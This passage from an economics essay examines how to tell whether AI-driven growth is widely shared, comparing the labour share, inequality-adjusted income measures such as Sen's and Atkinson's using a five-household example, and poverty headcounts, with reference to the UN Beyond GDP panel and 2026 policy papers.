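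*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, shows the same problem in a much more detailed model, which simulates the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total labour income is almost unchanged, because 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. But the total pay of cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is 31 percent lower, while builders, electricians and others gain nearly the same amount. Capital income is 81 percent higher. Restoring the cognitive workers' pay would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues say that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

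Even this understates the individual losses, because the model has only two groups of workers, everyone within a group earns the same wage, and a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

Tabarrok thinks the 9 percent figure makes the problem look too hard. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he points out that a retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain, and that a young person can go into nursing instead of accounting. He concedes that this would not help much by 2030. He also proposes moving taxes from pay to consumption. If workers receive 45 percent of income and account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar moved reduces their net tax burden by 55 cents. The assumption about consumption is doubtful during a boom in capital income, because the rich save more of what they receive. If workers still accounted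 for 60 percent of consumption, the relief would be 40 cents, and people with no pay would get nothing from the tax cut.

His precedents for large transfers are US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition, which came to roughly 5 percent. They show that governments can fund large transfers, but the first was an emergency measure and the second a single settlement, whereas displaced workers might need support for decades. The British money also went to people with property and political influence.

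### If growth disappoints

The transfer in the third scenario is small only because growth is so high. If the labour share fell to 22.9 percent and growth were 5 percent a year instead of 10, workers would need a transfer of 22 percent of GDP to catch up. A faster fall in the labour share would also require a larger transfer. If the share reached 22.9 percent after only five years of 10 percent growth, workers would need 18 percent of GDP that year.

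AI could plausibly displace many workers while adding little growth, if it is just good enough for firms to use in place of people but doesn't make the work much more productive. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain.

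Wages also depend heavily on how readily investors supply more machines and data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI if investors supply little extra capital when returns rise, and 30 percent higher if they supply as much as firms want at the usual return. The labour share differs by only eight points, at 41 percent in the first case and 49 percent in the second.

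Economists do not generally expect 10 percent growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists expected US growth to stay close to its trend until 2030 and gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. The 14 percent figure may be out of date, since AI has advanced a great deal since February. But even when asked to assume very rapid progress, they forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). If all of that were growth per head, the break-even share after ten years would still be about 52 percent. The economists also expected the richest tenth to hold 80 percent of wealth.

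### Countries that live on oil

Oil and gas economies are a useful precedent because a small workforce produces much of their income. When gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, employees' pay fell from about half of Norway's GDP in 2020 to little more than a third in 2022. Norwegians did not become poor, and the state took most of the windfall because it taxes oil profits at 78 percent and owns most of the largest producer. It puts this money into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per person, and spends roughly 3 percent of the fund each year. Norway's Gini index for disposable income is below 0.3, among the lowest in the world.

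Equatorial Guinea found large oil reserves in the 1990s. By 2006 its GDP per head was around $10,000, very high for the region, yet in a household survey that year 77 percent of the population fell below the national poverty line. Reliable figures for its labour share are hard to find, but it must have been low, since oil made up most of output and employed few people. A low labour share can therefore accompany either outcome. Norway and Equatorial Guinea differed in who controlled the revenue. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, while Equatorial Guinea had had the same ruler since 1979.

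Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The first payment was $1,000. The 2025 payment was also $1,000, which is worth less than a third as much after inflation. The dividend peaked at $3,284 in 2022. In 2016 the governor halved a dividend of about $2,000 to reduce a budget deficit, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature has to approve the money each time. Any plan to compensate workers with transfers faces the same risk that later payments will shrink, even if the first one is generous.

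Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, is more hopeful. Most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, retired or caring for someone, and welfare states already have ways to support them. He argues that more productive technology makes this easier. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, doubts that the boom will come but notes that US productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, when unions and other institutions spread the gains through wages. Both are right that sharing is feasible, but a legislature may not vote for it, especially if workers have less leverage than they had in 1960.

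### Bargaining power, political power and inheritance

Defenders of the labour share usually argue that it matters for reasons other than income. Phillips treats it as a measure of the balance of power between workers and owners. Before 2000, the share tended to rise when unemployment was low because employers had to compete for staff. In recent years it has fallen despite low unemployment, which econjared takes as a sign that workers have lost bargaining power.

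Historically, as the number of machines per worker has risen, the return on each machine has fallen and hourly wages have risen, because a worker can use only so many machines. This has limited capital owners' share of national income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that the limit disappears once machines can do everything workers do, since a new robot no longer needs a worker to be useful, and that income then goes to whoever owns the robots. They put the US Gini index at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares.

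In such an economy a person's income would depend mainly on what their parents owned and chose to pass on. Someone who lost the family fortune could not earn it back by working. A rise in total labour income would not remove this concern, because the concern is about people's relative position.

The political argument is that workers gained the vote partly because industry needed them, and might lose influence when it no longer does. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for governments to serve their citizens, and quotes a best case that resembles a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway. Trammell and Patel, however, think a democracy could survive full automation if people plan for it. They also think redistribution could become easier, because governments would no longer need to reward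 hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as undeserved. They see a bigger obstacle to redistribution in owners' ability to move new investment to countries with lower taxes.

The labour share may never get close to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that it could fall that far only if people had no advantage in any task or if returns on capital stayed high forever, however much capital accumulated. Fast progress also makes existing AI equipment obsolete sooner, which lowers the net return. He thinks capital's share could rise to 50, 60 or even 70 percent and then stop. His argument about the endpoint is persuasive, but it matters little for how to use the measure over the next ten or twenty years, because a labour share of 30 percent would already raise most of the concerns about power.

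The ordinary labour share is also a poor measure of workers' influence if a few people earn most of the pay. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell notes that top entertainers alone could keep the labour share up while typical wages shrink to a tiny part of GDP. The share of output that goes to the bottom 90 percent of earners would be a better indicator of influence.

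### Tax revenue

According to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), taxes on labour bring in two thirds of US federal revenue. As a percentage of GDP, this revenue equals the average tax rate on pay times the labour share. Korinek and Lockwood show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that the maximum revenue a government could raise from labour taxes shrinks towards zero relative to output as capital's share approaches 100 percent. They recommend relying more on consumption taxes, which also reach people who live on capital income.

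The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, considers the worry exaggerated. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, ITIF calculates that the labour share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year to reduce tax revenue at all, and to about 21 percent by the tenth year to keep revenue below where it started. This test is too easy to pass because it ignores inflation. The figures imply growth of about 4.5 percent a year, which is the US rate only if inflation is included, and the same number of dollars would buy much less after ten years. With 2 percent real growth and revenue adjusted for inflation, the same model gives a tenth-year threshold of about 39 percent instead of 21. As a share of GDP, revenue starts falling as soon as the labour share does, and it would drop from 17 to about 11 percent if the labour share fell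 to 21 percent. But ITIF also overstates the revenue loss, because it subtracts the lost tax on pay without adding any tax on the capital income that replaces it.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes taxes on capital when it estimates how AI would change federal debt. Official projections show the debt rising from 101 to 175 percent of GDP over 30 years.

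| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Debt after 30 years, relative to projections |
|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise in proportion | 0.5 points | 39% of GDP lower |
| All gains go to the top fifth | 0.5 points | 49% of GDP lower |
| The same, with many job losses | 0.5 points | 49% of GDP lower |
| All gains go to capital owners in the top fifth, with larger job losses | 1 point | 49% of GDP lower |

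In the last scenario, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP if the top fifth received the gains partly as pay. The difference comes from an assumed tax rate of 15 percent on the additional capital income, compared with an average of 25.9 percent on the top fifth's income as a whole. Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* objects that capital and labour face similar rates and that the apparent gap is mostly a matter of timing. But a tax that an investor can postpone for decades is worth less to the government, and under US law the tax on an unsold asset's gains can disappear when the owner dies. The lower rate therefore seems more realistic for a 30-year projection.

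Still, debt is lower than projected in all four scenarios, so growth outweighs the loss of labour taxes, much as in Tabarrok's calculation. But in the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP. Pensions already in payment, for instance, follow prices and not wages, so part of the improvement in the budget would come from retired people falling behind everyone else. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept spending that lags behind GDP for long.

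### Tying taxes or payments to the labour share

The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes new taxes on AI, lists Andrew Yang's proposed tax on computing power, Bill Gates's proposed tax on robots and the economist Simon Johnson's support for a compute tax. It says the falling labour share is part of the case for all three. These proposals use the labour share to justify a tax, but not to calculate it. A legislature could go further and write the measure into law, for example with a dividend that starts when the BLS figure drops below 50 percent.

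A dividend that depended on a low labour share could stop in a recession, just as people lost their jobs. As Marginal Revolution points out, the labour share reached local peaks in the downturns of 2008 and 2020 because output shrank by more than pay. The dividend could also start for the wrong reason, because a burst of inflation or a new tariff can lower the labour share.

The choice of series would matter as much as the threshold. The BLS figure is close to 50 percent, while DiSalvo and York calculate that capital takes only 17 to 24 percent of gross income. Each side in a budget dispute would have a respectable statistic to support it. Even a perfectly measured trigger would start payments in Tabarrok's third scenario but do nothing for the four households that lose when top earners take the gains.

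A trigger based on the break-even share would at least allow for growth, because it would start payments when total labour income fell below the level it would have reached without AI. But the law would have to specify that level. If growth with AI is 5 percent a year, the break-even share after ten years is 43 percent if legislators assume that growth would otherwise have been 1.5 percent, and almost 50 percent if they assume 3 percent. The difference between those two shares is worth about $2 trillion a year in today's economy.

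## Average income adjusted for inequality: the United Nations panel's attempt at a headline number

Unlike the labour share, household disposable income includes benefits and dividends as well as pay. Statisticians can also lower its average when incomes are unequal, so that money going to one executive counts for less than the same amount shared among many cleaners. In 2026 the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP considered a headline number of this kind to use alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on it.

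### The panel and its 31 indicators

UN member states asked for the panel in their September 2024 agreement, the Pact for the Future. They wanted a small number of indicators that any country could use alongside GDP. The Secretary-General appointed 14 experts in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs, and the panel published its report on 7 May 2026.

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recommends a dashboard of 31 separate indicators, ranging from deaths in conflict to loneliness, that are not combined into a single number. Many countries already collect close to half of them because they come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Only a few bear directly on who gets the gains from growth: household disposable income per head, the Gini index, the wealth share of the richest 1 percent, the underuse of labour, and the share of people below a poverty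 line tied to typical incomes in their country. The dashboard omits median income and the labour share, although the labour share is a Sustainable Development Goals indicator.

The panel thinks AI may repeat the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised average incomes but left many people's living standards stagnant for decades. It also expects AI to affect every part of its framework, so much that the definition of progress may have to change. Yet none of its indicators is directly about AI. The closest is the share of people with computer skills, for which about half of countries have data. Not having a direct AI indicator seems defensible for a dashboard of outcomes, since an AI boom that made people poorer should show up in their incomes, provided the income figures are good enough.

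The panel recommends developing a small number of headline indicators but did not agree on any, despite long deliberations. It describes two candidates as illustrations. One adjusts income for inequality, and the other adds health, the environment and possibly more. Lustig said at the launch that the hope was to eventually have "a single companion number to GDP", according to the United Nations transcript.

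### How the income adjustment works

The panel describes the simpler candidate in words, which amount to four steps.

1. Take household disposable income per head.
2. Choose a measure of inequality. The panel mentions the Gini index, the Atkinson index, the income share of the richest 1 percent, and a ratio of income shares.
3. Find the global median of that measure in a base year and keep it as a fixed reference.
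4. Adjust income upwards in countries that are less unequal than the reference, and downwards in countries that are more unequal.

The report gives no formula. With *y* for income per head, *G* for a country's Gini index and *G*₀ for the reference, the simplest one that fits the description is:

Adjusted income = y × (1 − G) / (1 − G₀)

Suppose the reference Gini index is 0.40. The five-household economy starts with a mean income of 100 and a Gini index of 0.44, so its adjusted income is 93.3. With the dividend, the mean is 200 and the Gini index is 0.376, which is below the reference, so adjusted income is 208.

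Dividing by (1 − G₀) multiplies every result by the same constant, so it doesn't change growth rates or country rankings. A country with typical inequality keeps its own income figure, and about half of all countries get a figure higher than their actual income, which probably helps in a UN negotiation. Keeping the reference fixed over time matters more, because if AI raised inequality everywhere and statisticians updated the reference each year, the deterioration would largely disappear from the adjusted figures.

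### Sen's formula and the five households

Without the reference, the formula is mean income times (1 − Gini), which Amartya Sen proposed in 1976 as a measure of real national income. If you draw two households at random, allowing the same one twice, the lower of their two incomes equals this number on average. The lower income is half the sum of the two incomes minus half the gap between them. Over all possible draws, half the sum averages to the mean, and half the gap averages to the mean times the Gini index.

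With five households there are 25 possible draws. The poorest household's income is the one written down in 9 of them, the next household's in 7, and those of the other three in 5, 3 and 1. These numbers are the weights that Sen's formula gives to each household. For the starting economy:

(9 × 20 + 7 × 40 + 5 × 70 + 3 × 110 + 1 × 260) / 25 = 56

The result is 76.8 when owners keep the gains, 124.8 with the dividend and 61.6 when top earners take them. This ranks the three outcomes sensibly, which neither GDP per head nor the labour share can do. But all three results are higher than the starting figure, even though two of the five households lose when owners keep the gains and four lose when top earners take them. When top earners take the gains, the four losses add up to 440 after weighting, and the richest household's gain of 580 has a weight of 1, so the adjusted figure rises by (580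 − 440) / 25, or 5.6.

The example makes Sen's formula look somewhat worse than it is because its richest household stands for a fifth of the population. In a large population, the weights fall steadily from 2 for the poorest person to almost 0 for the richest. Extra income that adds $100 to the mean adds $180 to Sen's figure if the poorest fifth share it equally and $20 if the richest fifth do. If only the top 1 percent share it, Sen's figure rises by $1, and small losses among everyone else would outweigh that. A statistical office therefore needs detailed data on the highest incomes. If it knew only the average income of each fifth, it would give the top 1 percent's gain 20 times too much weight.

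### Choosing how much inequality matters

Sen's weights depend only on a household's rank. Anthony Atkinson had suggested a more flexible method in 1970. He asked what income, if everyone received it, would be as good for society as the actual unequal distribution. The answer depends on a parameter, ε, for how strongly society dislikes inequality:

E = [ (x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n ]^(1/(1−ε))

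When ε is 1, the exponent 1/(1−ε) is undefined, and *E* is the geometric mean instead. The Atkinson index is the percentage by which *E* falls below mean income, so reducing mean income by that percentage gives *E*. When ε is 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, and *E* is the ordinary mean. A dollar is worth twice as much to a household with half the income when ε is 1, and four times as much when ε is 2.

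| Measure | Before | Owners keep the gains | A dividend shares them | Top earners take them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 83.8 | 131.2 | 177.1 | 110.0 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 69.3 | 78.1 | 157.0 | 57.1 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 48.9 | 32.7 | 128.2 | 26.7 |
| Sen's formula | 56.0 | 76.8 | 124.8 | 61.6 |
| Median income | 70 | 80 | 140 | 40 |

The dividend raises adjusted income at any value of ε, because every household gains. When owners keep the gains, adjusted income rises if ε is below about 1.2 and falls if it is higher. When top earners take the gains, the threshold is about 0.8.

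Government agencies use values of ε on both sides of these thresholds. The US Census Bureau publishes Atkinson indices with ε at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and at all three, even the outcome with four losers would count as progress. The British Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects uses 1.3 to weight gains to richer and poorer people, and at that value adjusted income falls from 62 to 57 when owners keep the gains.

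The Treasury's figure is also fairly cautious. Marc Fleurbaey (2026) points out in *On dashboards and indicators* that official guidelines of this kind account only for extra money doing less for people who already have a lot, and give no further priority to the badly off. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake would choose a higher value.

When ε is as high as 2, the adjusted figure depends heavily on the lowest recorded incomes, which are often wrong because surveys always find some people who report living on almost nothing. If a survey recorded the poorest household's initial income as 1 instead of 20, the adjusted figure would drop from 48.9 to 4.8. A reasonable compromise would be to publish results for two moderate values, perhaps 1 and 1.5, and to fix them in advance. A finance ministry that chose ε after seeing the data could reach almost any conclusion it wanted about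 a boom with unevenly shared gains.

Using the panel's other inequality measures would also change the conclusion. Multiplying mean income by (1 − the top group's share) gives the income of everyone outside the top group, divided by the whole population, so the top group's gains don't raise the figure. If the top group is the richest household, the figure falls from 48 to 32 when top earners take the gains, but rises to 58 when owners keep them, because the next richest household does well.

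Dividing average income by the ratio of the richest household's income to the poorest's goes further. If the richest household in the starting economy gained 100 and nobody else's income changed, the mean would rise from 100 to 120 and the ratio from 13 to 18, so the adjusted figure would fall by 13 percent. Fleurbaey sees this as a reason to reject such measures, since they can treat one person's gain as bad for society even when nobody loses. People who judge fairness by the gaps between incomes might accept that result. Accepting it should be a deliberate choice, but the panel lists the options as if any of them would do.

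### The median

Median income needs no parameter, and most people can easily understand it. The commission that Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi led for the French government recommended it in 2009 as a better guide to the typical household than average income. In the table, only median income and the Atkinson figures with ε at 1 or 2 fall when top earners take the gains. Poor data on the rich also has little effect on the median.

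But the median rises from 70 to 80 when owners keep the gains, even though the two poorest households lose income. Changes in the incomes of the bottom 40 percent don't affect the median as long as those households stay below the middle. A government could raise the median from 70 to 90 by taking 10 from each of the two poorest households and giving 20 to the middle one, but Sen's figure would fall from 56 to 53.6.

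The median, Sen's formula and the Atkinson index also do not depend on who has which income. Suppose automation cut the income of the household on 110 a day to 40 and raised that of the household on 40 to 110. Every figure in the table would stay the same. The Anthropic working paper's extreme scenario, in which office workers lose and electricians gain, involves a good deal of this kind of exchange. A measure of adjusted income can show that the distribution has not got worse, but to find out whether anyone has lost, statisticians need to follow the same households over time.

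### Penalties for poor health and a poor environment

The panel's broader candidate multiplies inequality-adjusted income by a factor for each further aspect of life, such as health or environmental quality. Each factor is below 1 when a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median country.

The measure is based on what Blanchet and Fleurbaey call equivalent income, which is the income that would leave a person in good health as well off as they are with their actual income and health. Suppose people would give up about 3 percent of their income for another year of life expectancy, and a country is four years short of the benchmark. Its adjusted income is then multiplied by e^(−0.03 × 4), or 0.887, so 124.8 becomes 110.7. The 3 percent is invented, but economists have estimated such trade-offs for health. The panel concedes that nobody has yet done so for several other aspects of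 life.

The factor only penalises shortfalls, so health would often not affect the result in rich countries. US life expectancy fell by more than two years between 2019 and 2021 but was still above the global median. With the median as the benchmark, this fall would not have changed the index as the panel describes it. The index could similarly fail to reflect worsening health in a rich country during an AI boom.

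The result also depends on whether the correction for health comes before or after averaging. The panel would correct the national average income using national averages for health, which gives the same result whether the sick people are rich or poor. Fleurbaey prefers to correct each person's income for their own health, then average the results with extra weight on the worst off. His method can show when the same people suffer several hardships, but it needs data on income and health for the same individuals, which many countries lack.

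### One number or many

Felice (2016) observed in *The Misty Grail* that recent decades had produced many new indicators but none had replaced GDP. Opinions differ on whether a better single number would succeed. Bizikova, who works on alternatives to GDP at a Canadian think tank, warns that dashboards with too many indicators may interest only small groups of officials and enthusiasts. The Stiglitz–Sen–Fitoussi commission saw the appeal of a headline figure but had doubts about composite indices, which combine several indicators with chosen weights. It accepted that their producers usually publish the weights, but objected that the ethical implications of those weights are "seldom made explicit or justified". It recommended that statistical offices publish the data needed to build several indices, so that people with different questions could each have their own index.

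Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, made this criticism most sharply when he called many composite indices "mashups". Their producers choose the components and weights with no economic theory or market prices to constrain them. His best example was the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. After a 2010 revision, a poor country with falling life expectancy could still raise its score through a small amount of economic growth, a trade-off that few readers of the index would have accepted if asked directly.

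A new proposal from UN-affiliated economists is open to the same objection. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, argue that AI threatens to widen the gap between average output and median living standards. They propose a Multidimensional Living Standards Index with five parts: work opportunities, disposable income, affordable necessities, economic security and environmental security. A full version with 40 to 50 indicators would come out every two or three years and a short version with two or three indicators per part every year. They compare the short version to a doctor's check of pulse and blood pressure and the full one to blood tests. The index would then form part of a new headline number:

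Gross National Sustainable Development = 0.4 × GDP per head + 0.6 × Living Standards Index

The panel also offers a version with equal weights. Both formulas need a rule for converting dollars into points. On a logarithmic scale like that of the Human Development Index, doubling GDP per head adds about 0.10 to an income score that runs from 0 to 1, and so adds 0.04 to the combined number. On a straight-line scale that ends at $200,000, a doubling from $80,000 adds 0.40 to the score and 0.16 to the combined number. Although the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 in both cases, living standards would have to fall four times as far on the straight-line scale to cancel the growth.

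The choice of indicators is a bigger problem for measuring shared gains. Samans and colleagues describe the index as the "median standard of living", but only the full version includes median household income. In their illustration of the short version, the income part uses the average wage, the poverty rate and labour productivity. When top earners take the gains in the five-household example, total pay and output both double. If the number of workers stayed the same, the average wage and productivity would also double, even though four households became poorer. Only the poverty rate could reflect their losses.

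Samans and colleagues have a good argument for limiting the index to material conditions. They want to persuade economic policymakers, who are used to hard data and may dismiss an index that includes trust or happiness. They also acknowledge that rights are not interchangeable, since better schools do not make up for a lack of housing, so they would publish the separate indicators.

Fleurbaey, who advised the UN panel on headline indicators, would start with an explicit view of what makes a society better off, derive the headline number from it, and then break that number down into a dashboard that shows why it changes. He thinks the usual procedure is backwards. Experts typically agree on a list of topics first, since everyone can add a favourite, and then look for a way to combine them. With no theory to guide the weights, they choose whatever is convenient, often equal weights.

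Under Sen's formula, the figure rises from 56 to 76.8 when owners keep the gains. If inequality had not changed, the doubling of mean income would have raised it to 112. The increase in inequality accounts for the 35.2 difference, which a dashboard could then divide by region or source of income. The formula already includes a weight for the Gini index, so nobody has to invent one.

Since people disagree about what a good society is, Fleurbaey wants several headline numbers, each with its own dashboard. He names four schools of thought that should each have a headline number. Egalitarians would give priority to the worst off, and utilitarians would add up everyone's well-being, for example as average life satisfaction. Meritocrats would compare the average outcomes of people from different backgrounds. Libertarians would compare what people keep after taxes and transfers with what they earned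 in the market.

The libertarian measure gives the opposite result in the five-household example. When owners keep the gains, every household keeps 100 percent of its market income. With the dividend, the poorest household has 7 times its market income and the richest has only 66 percent, so the richest counts as the worst off. Most people would find this perverse, but some voters see taxation this way, and Fleurbaey is right that no single index can satisfy both them and egalitarians.

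His argument for starting with the headline number is convincing, but four headline numbers with four dashboards would be at least as hard to communicate as 31 indicators. The task is easier if the question is only whether income gains are reaching most people, because the disagreement is then mainly about how much weight to give people with the lowest incomes. Two Atkinson figures and the median would cover most of that disagreement.

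### Incomes missing at the top

Household surveys often miss the rich, who are few, hard to reach and more likely to refuse. Those who do answer tend to understate their income from capital. Lustig herself has written about these "missing rich" with the economist Andrea Vigorito. The panel's annex would combine mean disposable income from the national accounts, which include the income of the rich, with the World Bank's Gini index, which relies largely on such surveys, and this mix can produce strange results.

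In the extreme case, the survey misses the richest of the five households. The Gini index among the other four is 0.31 at the start and 0.41 when top earners take the gains. Multiplying the full mean income by one minus these figures gives 69 and 119, an apparent improvement of 73 percent. The true figures are 56 and 61.6, an improvement of 10 percent. The error arises because the calculation treats the missing household's income as if it were distributed like everyone else's. If the survey instead found the richest household but recorded only half its income, the apparent improvement would be 12.5 percent, close to the true figure. The size of the error in practice therefore depends on whether surveys understate the incomes of the rich or miss rich households entirely.

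Some researchers use tax records to measure top income shares directly, but a top share describes only one part of the distribution. In November 2026, the World Inequality Database published a paper by Andrés Irarrázaval documenting a worldwide levelling of incomes that standard top shares do not show.

Disposable income also leaves out undistributed profits. When a company keeps its profits to build data centres, its shareholders become richer, but their disposable income does not rise. Suppose that owners keep the gains and companies retain 400 of the richest household's 710. The household's disposable income is then 310, the Gini index is 0.49 instead of 0.62, and Sen's figure is 60.8 instead of 76.8. Inequality seems to have risen only a little, although ownership of the new wealth is just as concentrated. This is a serious weakness in a boom led by companies that reinvest heavily. The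 panel's indicator for the wealth share of the richest 1 percent would help to capture these gains, but only about 30 percent of countries base that figure on their own surveys and wealth accounts, and much of the rest comes from models.

Decisions about when to pay out profits can also move the adjusted figure when nothing else has changed. Norway's Gini index jumped in 2005 and fell back in 2006 because owners took out large dividends before a new dividend tax began.

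Governments can raise the figure more easily by replacing free public services with cash, because disposable income leaves out those services. Suppose a government stops providing each household with health care worth 20 a day and gives it 20 in cash instead, which the household spends on the same care. Nobody is better off, but Sen's figure for the starting economy rises from 56 to 76, almost as large an increase as when output doubles and owners keep the gains. The panel wants future income data to include the value of public services, especially health and education, which would stop such a switch from raising the figure.

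### Old data

The panel describes inequality-adjusted income as "readily operational" because the data are widely available, but its annex describes gaps in the data. Only about 70 to 80 countries have reported household disposable income to the UN. The Gini index is available for 87 percent of countries, but on average they produce it only once every three years. In many poorer countries, the index is based on consumption, which is less unequal than income.

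During rapid automation, the delay could defeat the purpose of the adjustment, because statisticians would know the new mean income well before the new Gini index. If they used the old index of 0.44 in the meantime, adjusted income would be 112 in all three of the five-household outcomes, and for those years it would show no more about how income was shared than GDP per head does. Publishing the adjusted figure only when both parts refer to the same year would be slower but more honest.

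The delay is avoidable. In 2022 Thomas Blanchet, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman showed that researchers can estimate the US income distribution soon after each quarter's GDP figure by combining national accounts with monthly and quarterly data on jobs and pay. Their estimates also assign undistributed profits to the owners of companies. The estimates depend on assumptions about how top incomes move between tax years, but that is probably acceptable for an early warning.

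### The negotiations

Member states have taken over the work from the experts. Talks led by the ambassadors of Spain and Guyana opened in May 2026. The organisers received more than 160 written contributions over the summer and circulated a summary of the main issues on 4 September. According to the United Nations (2026), some participants want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single composite index.

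The talks, led by Spain and Malaysia, resumed on 10 November. They are to begin with thematic discussions and lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries are already working with indicators of this kind. Mexico has matched 21 of the panel's 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain tracks 59 measures of well-being.

A resolution could endorse the dashboard but postpone the headline number. The panel suggested that the UN consider setting up a scientific committee to develop one, and it expects the work as a whole to take a decade or more. A government that wants an adjusted income figure before AI has changed its economy will probably have to calculate its own, and most rich countries already have the data to do so.

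## Counting people below a consumption floor

Statisticians choose a minimum level of consumption and count the people below it. This headcount avoids the argument over how much weight each household's income should get. The incomes of the rich don't affect the result, so inaccurate data on them does little harm, and most voters can understand a result like "one person in ten is below the floor". The hard decisions are where to put the floor and what to count as consumption.

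### From a basket of needs to a headcount

Most poor countries set their poverty lines by the cost of basic needs. The method has four steps.

1. Statisticians list foods that supply enough calories, based on what people in the country actually eat, and add an allowance for clothing, shelter and other necessities.
2. They work out what this basket costs, and in later years they update the cost with a price index.
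3. Interviewers ask a sample of households what they consumed, including food they grew themselves, and statisticians divide the total by the number of people in the household.
4. The headcount rate is the share of people whose consumption is below the cost of the basket.

If the food costs $2 a day and poor households spend two thirds of their budgets on food, the floor is $3. An error in any step affects the count. For instance, if the price index is 10 percent too low, so is the floor, and people just above it are wrongly left out of the count.

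Development economists usually prefer to measure consumption rather than income. A farmer may earn almost all her income at harvest, but her family eats all year. Market traders often don't know their profits, but most people can recall roughly what they ate last week. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) adds that people can have no income but must always consume something, so an income survey can make people with savings look destitute. Rich countries mostly use income after tax, but almost all of the world's extreme poor live in countries with consumption surveys.

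During rapid automation, a consumption measure can miss recent losses. An office worker who loses her job may keep up her spending for a year or two by using savings or borrowing. A consumption survey would not show her loss until the money ran out.

### The World Bank's $3.00 line

The World Bank bases its global poverty line on the lines that poor countries have set for themselves, rather than pricing one basket of goods for the whole world. It converts these lines into international dollars, a unit that buys in every country what a US dollar buys in the United States. In 2025 it had comparable lines for 23 low-income countries. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the median was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04 per person per day, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

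The old line was $2.15 in 2017 prices, and US inflation alone would have raised it only to $2.38. Most of the remaining increase to $3.00 came from better surveys in several low-income countries, mainly in West Africa. These surveys recorded more of what people consume, such as meals outside the home, and the governments raised their poverty lines to match. Our World in Data calculates that about 540 million people would have been in extreme poverty in 2024 if the line had only kept up with inflation. At the $3.00 line, the count was 817 million. The count rose even though the same update raised the estimated incomes of the world's poorest people.

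The World Bank applied its usual method and still publishes figures for the old line, so this was not manipulation. But *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (Moatsos, 2025) points out that a commission under Anthony Atkinson had advised the Bank not to change the line until 2030, and that the Bank has since changed it twice. A government that used a headcount to judge an AI boom would have good reason to follow the commission's advice.

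The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of the world's population, lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2024, and projects 811 million, or 9.8 percent, for 2026. In its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), the World Bank describes the rate as unchanged since 2019 and expects the number of people below this line to be higher in 2030 unless incomes per head grow faster.

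### A floor of $25 for the five households

Rich countries' poverty lines are far above $3.00 a day. Britain's is about $32 and Norway's about $43 in the same units. A floor of $25 would therefore be modest for a rich economy. For simplicity, we assume households near the floor spend everything they receive.

| Floor of $25 a day | Before | Owners keep the gains | A dividend shares them | Top earners take them |
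|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households below the floor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Headcount rate | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Average shortfall, as a share of the floor | 4% | 12% | 0% | 16% |
| Average squared shortfall | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.080 |

The headcount gets two of the three outcomes right, although when top earners take the gains, it doesn't reflect the losses of the two households that remain above the floor. When owners keep the gains, the headcount doesn't change, even though the poorest household's income falls from 20 to 10.

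In 1976, Amartya Sen argued that a measure of poverty should rise when a poor person becomes poorer, and also when money moves from a poor person to someone better off. The headcount fails both tests. Suppose that top earners take the gains and the government then moves $5 a day from the poorest household, which has $10, to the next poorest, which has $20. The headcount rate falls from 40 to 20 percent because the second household, now with $25, reaches the floor, while the first is left with $5.

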